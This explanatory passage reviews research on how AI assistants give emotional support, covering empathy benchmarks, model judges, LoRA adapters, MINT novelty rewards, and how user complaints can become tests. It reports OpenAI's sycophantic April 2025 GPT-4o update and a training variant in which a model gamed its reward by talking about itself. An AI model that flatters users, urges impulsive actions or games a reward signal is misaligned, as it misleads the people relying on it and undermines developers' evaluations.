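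Still, the metric seems poorly suited to these complaints. Warmth raises the score, so relentless cheerfulness can't lower it. The metric also scores each reply separately, while several participants objected to hearing the same sort of encouragement throughout. Exploration, one of the three components, could hardly distinguish the groups, since scores were close to zero in both. This was probably because the researchers had told GPT-4o not to ask for the participant's opinion.

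### Agreeing with experts

Language models did much better in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, which Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated 50 conversations from each of four collections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions about the same conversations.

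One collection came from a pilot of Lend an Ear, a role-playing exercise in which people practise offering support. Each participant had three four-minute conversations with an AI playing someone describing a problem at work. In all four collections, the supporter being assessed was human, so the results don't show how well the models judge replies written by AI.

The models received far more guidance than GPT-4o had in SENSE-7. In one of the prompt's examples, a person says they are too drained for yoga and the supporter tells them to push themselves. The prompt explains why this feels like poor listening and suggests asking permission before giving advice. Each model was also given three examples with the experts' scores.

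The table gives the results for Lend an Ear as weighted kappas, which run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement) and penalize large disagreements more than small ones. The crowd workers were paid online raters without expert training.

| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd workers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
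| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Across all 21 questions in the four collections, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts. Gemini's slightly higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than the experts, because the researchers compared it with the middle of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, and because Gemini had learned from examples the experts had scored.

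The result for unsolicited advice is encouraging for detecting replies that start with solutions, but the question is about how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave, not whether it came before any acknowledgement. The paper's supplement, which seems to calculate agreement differently, also gives lower agreement on advice: 0.47 for Gemini, 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for Claude.

Gemini was much worse at recognising when a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, and the other two models did no better. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowd workers put it in four different categories, including validation. A developer who relied on Gemini's scores might count the advice accurately and still miss replies that dismiss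 people's feelings.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Lend an Ear experiment with 968 people. Participants reliably recognised replies that met criteria like the experts' as more expressive of empathy, so those criteria reflect more than professional taste. But the paper notes that good empathic communication depends heavily on context and often can't be scored by simple rules.

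### Choosing between two replies

In *HEART* (2026), judges compare two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one. It uses 280 conversations in which one crowd worker plays a person in difficulty and another plays a supporter, each cut off where the person shows distress or asks for help. In another 20, a language model rewrote the person's messages to be angry or resistant. For each conversation, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 wrote the next reply in one to three sentences.

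Human raters picked the reply that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically, without a scoring guide. Models acting as judges had a guide that covered sounding human, acknowledging feelings, responding to the details, moving the conversation forward and staying within the supporter's role.

In *HEART*, human raters comparing a model's reply with a person's preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. The paper also ranks the models and human replies using Elo ratings. GPT-5 came first with 1,612, followed by Polaris 4.0 with 1,604 and OpenAI's o3 with 1,588. The best human replies scored 1,510. A lead of about 100 points implies winning roughly 64% of comparisons. Some of the paper's authors work for Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, and the paper promotes that model's speed as well as its score.

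The model judges agreed with human raters in 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, almost as often as the human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). In emotionally ambiguous cases, where the raters had no clear favourite, agreement fell to 61.3%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

When the model judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to choose warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." Users complain about this kind of reply, so the disagreements matter more here than the overall rate. If a developer used these judges to choose between versions of an assistant, they could favor the version with more stock sympathy in some close comparisons.

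Adding more judges might not help. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with one another in 85.9% of comparisons, more often than they agreed with people. If they share a preference for generic warmth, averaging their votes will preserve it.

*HEART* also collects only one new reply per conversation, so it can't detect repetition. Its 20 hostile conversations are closer to what happens when a user's complaint is ignored. In these, human supporters more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. The leading models did no better than the average human, although 20 conversations are too few to measure the gap precisely.

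### Why recipients are harder to match

Kumar and colleagues tested directly whether experts can tell how a recipient felt. They used a collection in which people had recorded a personal difficulty and received a written reply, and compared outsiders' ratings with the recipients' own. Median agreement with recipients was 0.11 for experts and 0.33 for crowd workers. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd workers may have agreed more because they, like the recipients, tended to give high ratings. The researchers don't report how well Gemini matched the recipients, but a model that has learned to rate like the experts may well agree with recipients just as poorly.

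Experts can answer many questions about what a supporter wrote by pointing to a sentence. For example, "you should go back to yoga" is unsolicited advice if nobody asked for suggestions. The experts in Lend an Ear agreed well with one another on questions about advice and about encouraging the person to say more. They agreed less about whether a supporter had shown understanding, which requires more interpretation.

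A recipient's rating also depends on things that aren't in the transcript, such as the videos that P24 wanted but never requested. Another SENSE-7 participant, P36, gave more of a clue by writing about young children's overexposure to technology before asking for moral stories to share with them. P36 expected the stories to be about technology. A careful judge might infer that, and newer models may be better at it than GPT-4o was, but even a better model can't detect a wish that the user never expressed.

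People also use rating scales differently. In Suh and colleagues' statistical model of whole-conversation ratings, the assistant, the task, poor turns and participants' measured characteristics explained 29.4% of the variation. Allowing for each participant's general tendency to rate high or low raised this to 49.8%. A judge that sees only the transcript has no information about that tendency, which limits how well it can predict the rating, even if it assesses every reply correctly.

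Developers may only need to find the replies that drew complaints, rather than predict every rating, but those replies are rare. Suppose that 4% of replies are poor, roughly the share known to have a poor mark in SENSE-7, and that a judge catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 28 of the 40 poor ones and 96 of the other 960, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Researchers could measure the real rates using SENSE-7's ratings of individual replies.

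## Using complaints to change how assistants respond

Suppose the woman whose manager laughed at her draft presses thumbs-down under the assistant's first reply and types "it jumped to solutions". The developer learns that one reply disappointed one person, but not what the assistant should have written or when it should write that way again. Telling the assistant to "be more empathetic" would probably make it express sympathy everywhere, including in replies about spreadsheets. The developer needs a testable rule and examples of conversations where applying it would be a mistake.

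### Turning the complaint into a test

The rule might read, "If the user has expressed a feeling and hasn't asked for advice, respond to something specific they said, and don't give advice until they want it." Without the word "specific", the assistant could comply by writing "I'm sorry to hear that" and then waiting.

The rule also needs exceptions. Someone who asks a question should get an answer, and someone in danger or short of time should get the practical step straight away. If the assistant's own mistake caused the frustration, it should correct the mistake. A user who has said they prefer blunt suggestions should keep getting them.

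A developer can test most of this by changing one detail of the woman's message at a time.

| What the woman writes | What the assistant should do | How it could over-correct |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager read her draft to the team and laughed, and she wanted to disappear | Respond to the humiliation and leave out advice for now | Pile on sympathy that would fit any bad day |
| The same, plus "What should I say to my manager tomorrow?" | Acknowledge it briefly, then suggest some wording | Ask how she feels instead of answering |
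| The same, plus a meeting with HR in ten minutes that she hasn't prepared for | Tell her what to bring | Open with a paragraph about how hard this must be |
| The same, plus a plan to resign tonight in an email to the whole company | Acknowledge why she wants to leave, and question the email | Tell her to send it |
| Only "How do I ask a manager for written feedback?" | Answer the question | Assume that she is upset |

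Replies vary, so the developer should send each message many times. In longer versions, the user should spend a dozen turns on something else before she mentions crying in the car. A person or a model judge then checks whether each reply gave advice before she wanted it or withheld help she had asked for. Some ratings should also come from people who discuss their own problems with the assistant.

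Counting only early advice can make a bad change look good. Suppose a model is tested on 100 conversations in which the user wants to be heard and 100 in which the user wants an answer. Before retraining, it advises too early in 60 of the first group and withholds an answer in 5 of the second. After retraining, the figures are 10 and 40. Early advice has become much less common, but if one in five real conversations comes from someone who wants to be heard, the overall failure rate has risen from 16% to 34%.

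### Asking what kind of help the user wants

The first message often doesn't show whether someone wants advice, but the assistant can ask. Zhan and colleagues reproduce a version of the guide that Kumar and colleagues gave their model judges, and it recommends asking. For the person too drained for yoga, it suggests mentioning some ideas and asking whether the person wants them, "or do you just need me to listen right now?"

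Not every question helps. In another of the guide's examples, someone says they are running on empty and the supporter asks, "What ways have you tried to recharge yourself?" The guide treats this as problem-solving that comes too early, even though it contains no advice, so a test that looked only for suggestions would miss it. The guide also marks down a supporter who asks a detached, listless person whether they are going through depression, because a yes-or-no question discourages the person from saying more.

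To the woman, the assistant might write, "Having it read out in front of everyone sounds humiliating. Do you want to work out what to say to your manager, or tell me more about this morning first?" The reply acknowledges her specific situation before offering her a choice. If she chooses to talk, the assistant should remember that for the next few turns instead of asking again.

Asking permission before giving advice has drawbacks, though. It adds a turn for someone in a hurry, and it is unnecessary when a person has already written "what do I do?" If the assistant asked after every sad message, the question would become another stock phrase. The empathy prompt in SENSE-7 included asking permission before advising, but the effect of asking on its own is unknown.

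Some people also don't know what they want. In a practice conversation that Zhan and colleagues reproduce, a person worn out after a promotion says they aren't sure what they need. The human supporter answers, "let's keep talking and try to figure out what you need." That suits the person better than a choice between advice and listening would. The reply to the same person from a small model the researchers had trained was, "You're not asking for a solution, just space to feel what you're going through." This may have been right, but the reply presented a guess as something the person had said.

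### Repair after a user objects

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes advise too soon, so it also needs to recover when the user objects. Objections can be easy to miss because they are often polite. In another of the practice conversations, a human supporter tells an AI playing a person under stress, "I could have typed exactly the same thing!" and starts to explain what helped. The AI character thanks the supporter but says it is "looking for someone to really understand how overwhelming it all feels". The supporter replies by asking whether the character is seeing a doctor or a therapist.

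A user who writes "I appreciate you trying to help, but" and then asks for something else is raising an objection that a search for angry words would miss.

Suppose the woman writes, "I didn't ask what to do." An apology followed by a shorter list would repeat the mistake that P60 complained about in SENSE-7. A better reply would be, "You're right, I went straight to the meeting. You said you wanted to disappear. Was it the laughing, or that everyone was watching?" It admits the mistake in a few words and returns to what she said before the advice. A longer apology would shift the conversation to the assistant.

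The test for repair needs to cover more than the next reply, so a developer could count how many of the following three replies contain advice the user still hasn't asked for. The user should then write, "OK, so what do I say tomorrow?", to check that the assistant still gives advice when asked.

A user might also object to the substance of a reply. If the assistant has questioned her plan to email the whole company and she writes "stop arguing and just support me", it can be gentler and briefer but should not start calling the email a good idea. Teaching the assistant to give way to every complaint would make it sycophantic.

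### A separate adapter for each context

Shayegani and colleagues built their training method around what SENSE-7 participants wanted and complained about. People wanted different amounts of empathy for different tasks, so the researchers grouped the eight kinds of task into four contexts and trained an "expert adapter" for each.

An adapter is a small set of numbers added to a model whose original numbers, or weights, stay fixed. The researchers used LoRA, a common type. If W is a large grid of the model's weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are much narrower grids that training can change. The researchers set the narrow dimension to 32. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B and A together then hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Because adapters are this small, a developer can keep several for one model and switch between them.

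The 672 real conversations were too few for training, so the researchers generated more. GPT-4o wrote opening messages modelled on real ones, including one from a person whose boss keeps criticising them in front of colleagues. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, then wrote both sides of conversations lasting up to ten turns. GPT-4o wrote new versions of the assistant's replies in two styles, without seeing the originals. For the empathetic style, the researchers gave it instructions such as "don't jump into solutions and suggestions too quickly". For the unempathetic style, they told it to do what users had complained about, such as repeating a solution or mentioning the limits of being an AI. They trained the adapters on the empathetic replies, and trained the models that scored the results to prefer those replies to the unempathetic ones.

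This turns complaints directly into training data. One problem is that all 17 opening messages the paper prints for distressing, social and personal situations ask for advice, with endings such as "What should I do?" If the rest are similar, the adapters had few examples of people who only wanted to be heard, and the woman's complaint is about those people.

The instructions also recommend stock phrases such as "You will do great, I am here to support you". They suggest telling people that their situation is not as bad as they think, which would count as dismissing someone's emotions under Kumar and colleagues' guide. For people learning a skill, the suggested phrases include "I know how intelligent and hardworking you are", which the assistant cannot know. The same prompt asks for a high level of empathy, although participants had wanted much less of it for learning than for personal problems.

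The researchers compared the adapters with an unmodified model and with a system prompt describing the desired empathy. The table gives two scores out of 1 for Llama-3-8B, the first from a scoring model the researchers trained and the second from GPT-4o.

| Context | Unmodified | System prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing, social and personal situations | 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.71 |
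| Learning skills | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Work issues, career and self-improvement | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.69 |
| Work assignments and writing | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.72 |

The adapters scored highest throughout, but the size of their lead depended on the scorer. For work issues, which could include the woman's, the adapter beat the system prompt by 0.22 with the trained model as scorer and by only 0.06 with GPT-4o. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, had lower scores but improved similarly with the adapters.

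Shayegani and colleagues also report that the average gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they got shrank from 0.49 to 0.12. They give the reduction as 72.66%, which is probably an average of the reductions for separate tasks, since the two overall figures imply about 76%. The 0.12 comes from another trained scoring model's predictions, not from users, and that model's scores correlated at 0.43 with SENSE-7 participants' own ratings.

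No person rated the adapters' replies, and the scoring was partly circular. The trained scorers had learned to prefer GPT-4o's empathetic rewrites, and the adapters had learned to imitate those same rewrites. GPT-4o's scoring instructions quoted a user who wanted more than "I'm sorry to hear that", but an example of empathy in the same instructions included "I'm really sorry you're experiencing this issue". An adapter that had learned stock phrases of sympathy could therefore score well with either the trained scorers or GPT-4o.

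The comparison over time has the same weakness. Shayegani and colleagues scored conversations of two, six and ten turns and found that the adapters' scores changed least. Scores with the system prompt fell more, especially for Phi-3-mini, and the unmodified models did worst. The researchers attributed part of the prompt's poorer performance to its length, because Llama-3-8B had written more coherent practice conversations when its system prompt was short. They didn't test a short prompt against the adapters.

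The sample replies show the kind of reassurance the adapters kept up. After several turns about a cancer diagnosis, the user asks how a type of drug called a checkpoint inhibitor works. The unmodified model explains and recommends consulting a doctor. The adapted model surrounds its explanation with "But don't worry, I am here to help you navigate this information" and "You're doing an amazing job". The first phrase comes almost word for word from the instructions used to create its training data. Some patients would find this comforting, but others would have to search for the answer.

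A working assistant would also have to choose the right adapter. The researchers tested each adapter only in its own context, but real conversations move between contexts. The woman might begin by describing her humiliation, ask for help rewriting the draft, and then mention that she cried. The researchers suggest blending adapters as a conversation develops, but they haven't tried it.

### Rewarding a change of approach

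MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training) addresses the complaint about repetition. Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on the 322 emotional-support conversations they had used to study repetition. At each point in a conversation, the model writes eight possible replies, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

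Part of each score rates the reply's quality and comes from PsychoCounsel, a model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to predict which reply in each pair is better. The other part rewards the reply for using different tactics from the previous turn.

To calculate this novelty reward, an automatic labeller counts each of the ten tactics in the two replies. The researchers add 0.1 to every count so that none is zero, then turn the counts into shares. If P(k) is tactic k's share of the previous reply and Q(k) is its share of the new one, the reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

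D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(k) × ln[Q(k) / P(k)]

The sum runs over all ten tactics, and the researchers cap it at 5. It is zero when both replies use the same mix of tactics and grows as the mixes diverge.

Suppose the assistant's previous reply to the woman validated once and advised once. Adding 0.1 to the count for each of the ten tactics brings the total to 3. Validation and advice then each have a share of 1.1/3, or 0.367, and the other eight tactics have 0.033 each. She then writes that she keeps seeing everyone's faces.

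| Possible reply | Tactics | Novelty reward |
|---|---|---|
| "That's understandable. Try going for a walk." | Validation, advice | 0 |
| "That's understandable. Whose face is the worst?" | Validation, questioning | 0.80 |
| "You can still see them all watching. Whose face is the worst?" | Paraphrasing, questioning | 1.60 |

In the last reply, paraphrasing and questioning each rise from 0.033 to 0.367, and each contributes 0.367 × ln(11), or about 0.88. Validation and advice each fall by the same factor of 11 and contribute −0.08, so the total is 1.60.

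A reply consisting of "That happened to me too" and "You've got this" would also score 1.60, because self-disclosure and empowerment are new as well. The quality reward is meant to stop the model from giving such a reply. Before adding the two rewards, the researchers rescale each so that the best of the eight replies gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They also reduce the total for replies longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

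For the test, each model wrote the next reply at 315 points in 50 conversations conducted by human supporters. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the replies from 1 to 5. A score of 1 for unsolicited advice means the reply contained none.

| Model and method | Words per reply | Overall empathy | Unsolicited advice | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, unmodified | 70 | 3.60 | 1.99 | 0.51 |
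| Smaller, prompt listing tactics already used | 66 | 3.89 | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| Smaller, quality reward only | 199 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Smaller, MINT | 171 | 4.54 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Larger, unmodified | 75 | 3.75 | 2.01 | 0.57 |
| Larger, prompt listing tactics already used | 73 | 3.78 | 1.69 | 0.40 |
| Larger, quality reward only | 205 | 4.62 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Larger, MINT | 170 | 4.67 | 1.11 | 0.42 |

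MINT raised the empathy score by an average of 25.3% over the unmodified models. The quality reward alone raised it by about 23%. The novelty reward did more to reduce unsolicited advice, which fell by 40% in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Since the scale starts at 1, these drops took both models most of the way to giving no unsolicited advice.

Stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.42 in the larger model. A supporter choosing the same number of tactics at random would score about 0.47, so fewer tactics per reply can't explain the drop. In the smaller model, stickiness stayed at 0.51, but training for quality alone had raised it to 0.65, so the novelty reward still had an effect.

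Without any training, a prompt that listed the tactics used in earlier turns and asked for different ones did at least as well as MINT against repetition. It brought stickiness down to 0.40 in both models. This was lower than MINT's stickiness, although the abstract describes MINT as beating every alternative on both empathy and repetition. The prompt's replies were also less than half as long as MINT's, but they scored lower for empathy.

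Another version of the training rewarded models for using many tactics within one reply, but the larger model's score for shifting attention to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23, and unsolicited advice also increased. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so the model could apparently get a higher reward by talking about itself, although it had no experiences to share.

Zhan and colleagues didn't test the trained models with live users, citing the risks of asking people to confide real distress to an experimental system. Each test reply followed a human supporter's previous message, so stickiness measured how much the model's tactics overlapped with that person's. In a live conversation, a MINT model would have to vary its own tactics, and its previous reply would usually contain about five of them, compared with two in a human supporter's. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance,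 the test also can't show whether anyone felt better understood after a repair.

The judge's preferences also matter. The judge agreed well with experts on unsolicited advice (weighted kappa 0.76) but poorly on dismissing emotions (0.35), and the researchers checked its agreement only on human replies. In one conversation, the person has accepted the idea of therapy and is thanking the supporter. The human supporter offers to come over, watch TV and drink wine, and scores 2.83 out of 5. The larger MINT model scores 5 for more than 100 words of praise with three questions, although the person seemed ready to stop.

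That reply starts with "It sounds like you're" and ends by asking about one small next step. So do the same model's replies in the other two conversations printed in the paper, about burnout and a lost job. Three examples are too few to show a habit, but the novelty reward could not have detected one, because it compares each turn's tactics only with those of the previous turn. A model that alternated between two fixed routines would earn the full reward. The closing question may also be advice phrased as a question, and the automatic labeller tagged two of the three as both advice and questioning.

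### Training on approval

A developer could collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and train the model to earn more approval, instead of writing rules. OpenAI added a training signal based on such ratings to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and it probably helped make the model sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

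An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. The woman says she will resign tonight by emailing the whole company. One reply acknowledges why she wants to leave and questions the email, while the other tells her to send it. Suppose the main signal scores them 0.8 and 0.4, and predicted approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the cautious reply wins by 0.74 to 0.50. If its share falls to 40% and the scores stay the same, the agreeable reply wins by 0.70 to 0.62.

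OpenAI's pre-launch checks missed the problem. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI said the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". That behavior would have been dangerous for the woman on the night she planned to resign.

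In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Former employee Ryan Lowe, in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

Ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the woman might give one because the assistant advised too soon or because it questioned her email, and the developer should fix only the first. A short list of reasons under the button would separate many such cases. Asking her the next day whether the reply had helped would catch some of what an immediate rating misses. Developers could then use the complaints to write new test conversations without directly rewarding the model for approval.

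After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. A developer addressing the woman's complaint could use the over-correction tests in the same way. If the new version endorses the resignation email more often than the old one did, the developer shouldn't release it, even if users prefer its tone.

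### What developers' guidelines ask for

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. The company uses it in training and evaluation, and revises it as it learns from use. In a summary of an earlier revision, OpenAI describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says it can be adapted. In the Model Spec's sample reply to a suicidal user, for example, the assistant offers to keep listening.

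Anthropic puts more emphasis on judgement. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), the company quotes the aim of its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, as "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". It argues that no document can anticipate every value that will come up in millions of conversations.

For the woman's first message, the two approaches might well recommend the same reply. Explicit rules are easier to turn into tests, but someone has to foresee each situation, such as the meeting in ten minutes. Judgement can cover unforeseen situations, but testers then have to agree on what good judgement would have been. Neither a warm default style nor good general judgement specifies when advice should begin, so a developer at either company would still need something like the table of test messages.

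Anthropic has also measured the values Claude expresses in 300,000 real conversations. One scale in that study runs from emotional warmth to rigour, and it could show whether a new model leans further towards warmth than the last. It would be less useful for checking the reply that acknowledges the woman's anger and questions her email, because that reply is both warm and rigorous and could land in the middle, along with replies that are neither.

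Publishing a guideline doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the April update, which made GPT-4o sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy.

Training on the guideline may not be enough either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore learn to listen before advising in conversations that resemble its training examples but still give early advice in others.

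The developer can check whether the improvement carries over to other situations by keeping some kinds of conversation out of training and testing the model on them. If the training examples are about humiliation at work, the tests should include a bereavement, a message in another language, and a user who mentions a divorce halfway through fixing a spreadsheet. If early advice becomes rare in the office conversations but stays common in the others, the model has probably learned only how to answer complaints about managers.
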